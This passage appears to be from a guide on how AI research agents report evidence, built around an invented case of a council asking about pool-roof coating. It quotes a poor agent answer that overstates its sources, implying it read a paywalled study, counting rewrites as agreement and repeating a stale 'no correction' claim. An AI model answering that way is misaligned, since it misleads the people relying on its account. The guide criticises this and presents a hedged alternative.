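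A developer can also build the limit into the system. *MuninAI* (2026), a research assistant for small groups, requires its reading agent to quote a supporting sentence before it answers, and to decline if it can't find one. A quotation is quick to check and rules out many unsupported claims. It does not show that the copy is current or that the page is the original source, so an accurate quotation from a bad rewrite would still pass.

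### One question, two answers

In an invented example, the Aldermere council asks an agent in December whether a protective coating would slow corrosion in the pool's new roof. The agent finds a study of 40 pool roofs but can open only the abstract, because the journal charges for the full text. According to the abstract, coated roofs had 60% less corrosion after five years. Three AI-written pages reword the abstract and add nothing. The agent also opens the journal's corrections page but receives a stored copy dated 2 June. That copy lists no correction to the study, because the journal didn't correct the figure to 35% until September.

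A poor answer cites all five pages:

> Yes. Research on 40 pool roofs shows that the coating reduces corrosion by 60%. Most sources agree, and the journal has issued no correction.

"Research shows" implies that the agent read the study. "Most sources agree" presents one abstract and its copies as several findings. The statement about corrections was true in June but is false in December. Every link works, and four of the five pages contain the 60% figure, so a quick check would make the answer look well supported.

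A better answer cites only the abstract and the corrections page:

> One study suggests that it would, but I'd check the figure before relying on it. According to the abstract, coated roofs had 60% less corrosion after five years than uncoated ones. I could not open the full paper, so I don't know how the researchers chose the 40 roofs. I searched freely available pages four times and found no second study. My copy of the journal's corrections page lists no change to this study, but it dates from 2 June, so it's worth checking the live page.

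This answer leaves out the three rewrites because they give the council no further reason to believe the figure. If the council had asked how widely the result was reported, the agent should have mentioned them and said they repeat the abstract. If the fetcher had not supplied a date for the corrections page, the agent should have said it could not tell how old its copy was. Replying only "insufficient evidence" would have withheld a relevant study.

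Both answers give the outdated figure of 60%, but the better one identifies the page where the council will find the corrected figure of 35%. The poor one leaves the council believing that there is no correction to look for.
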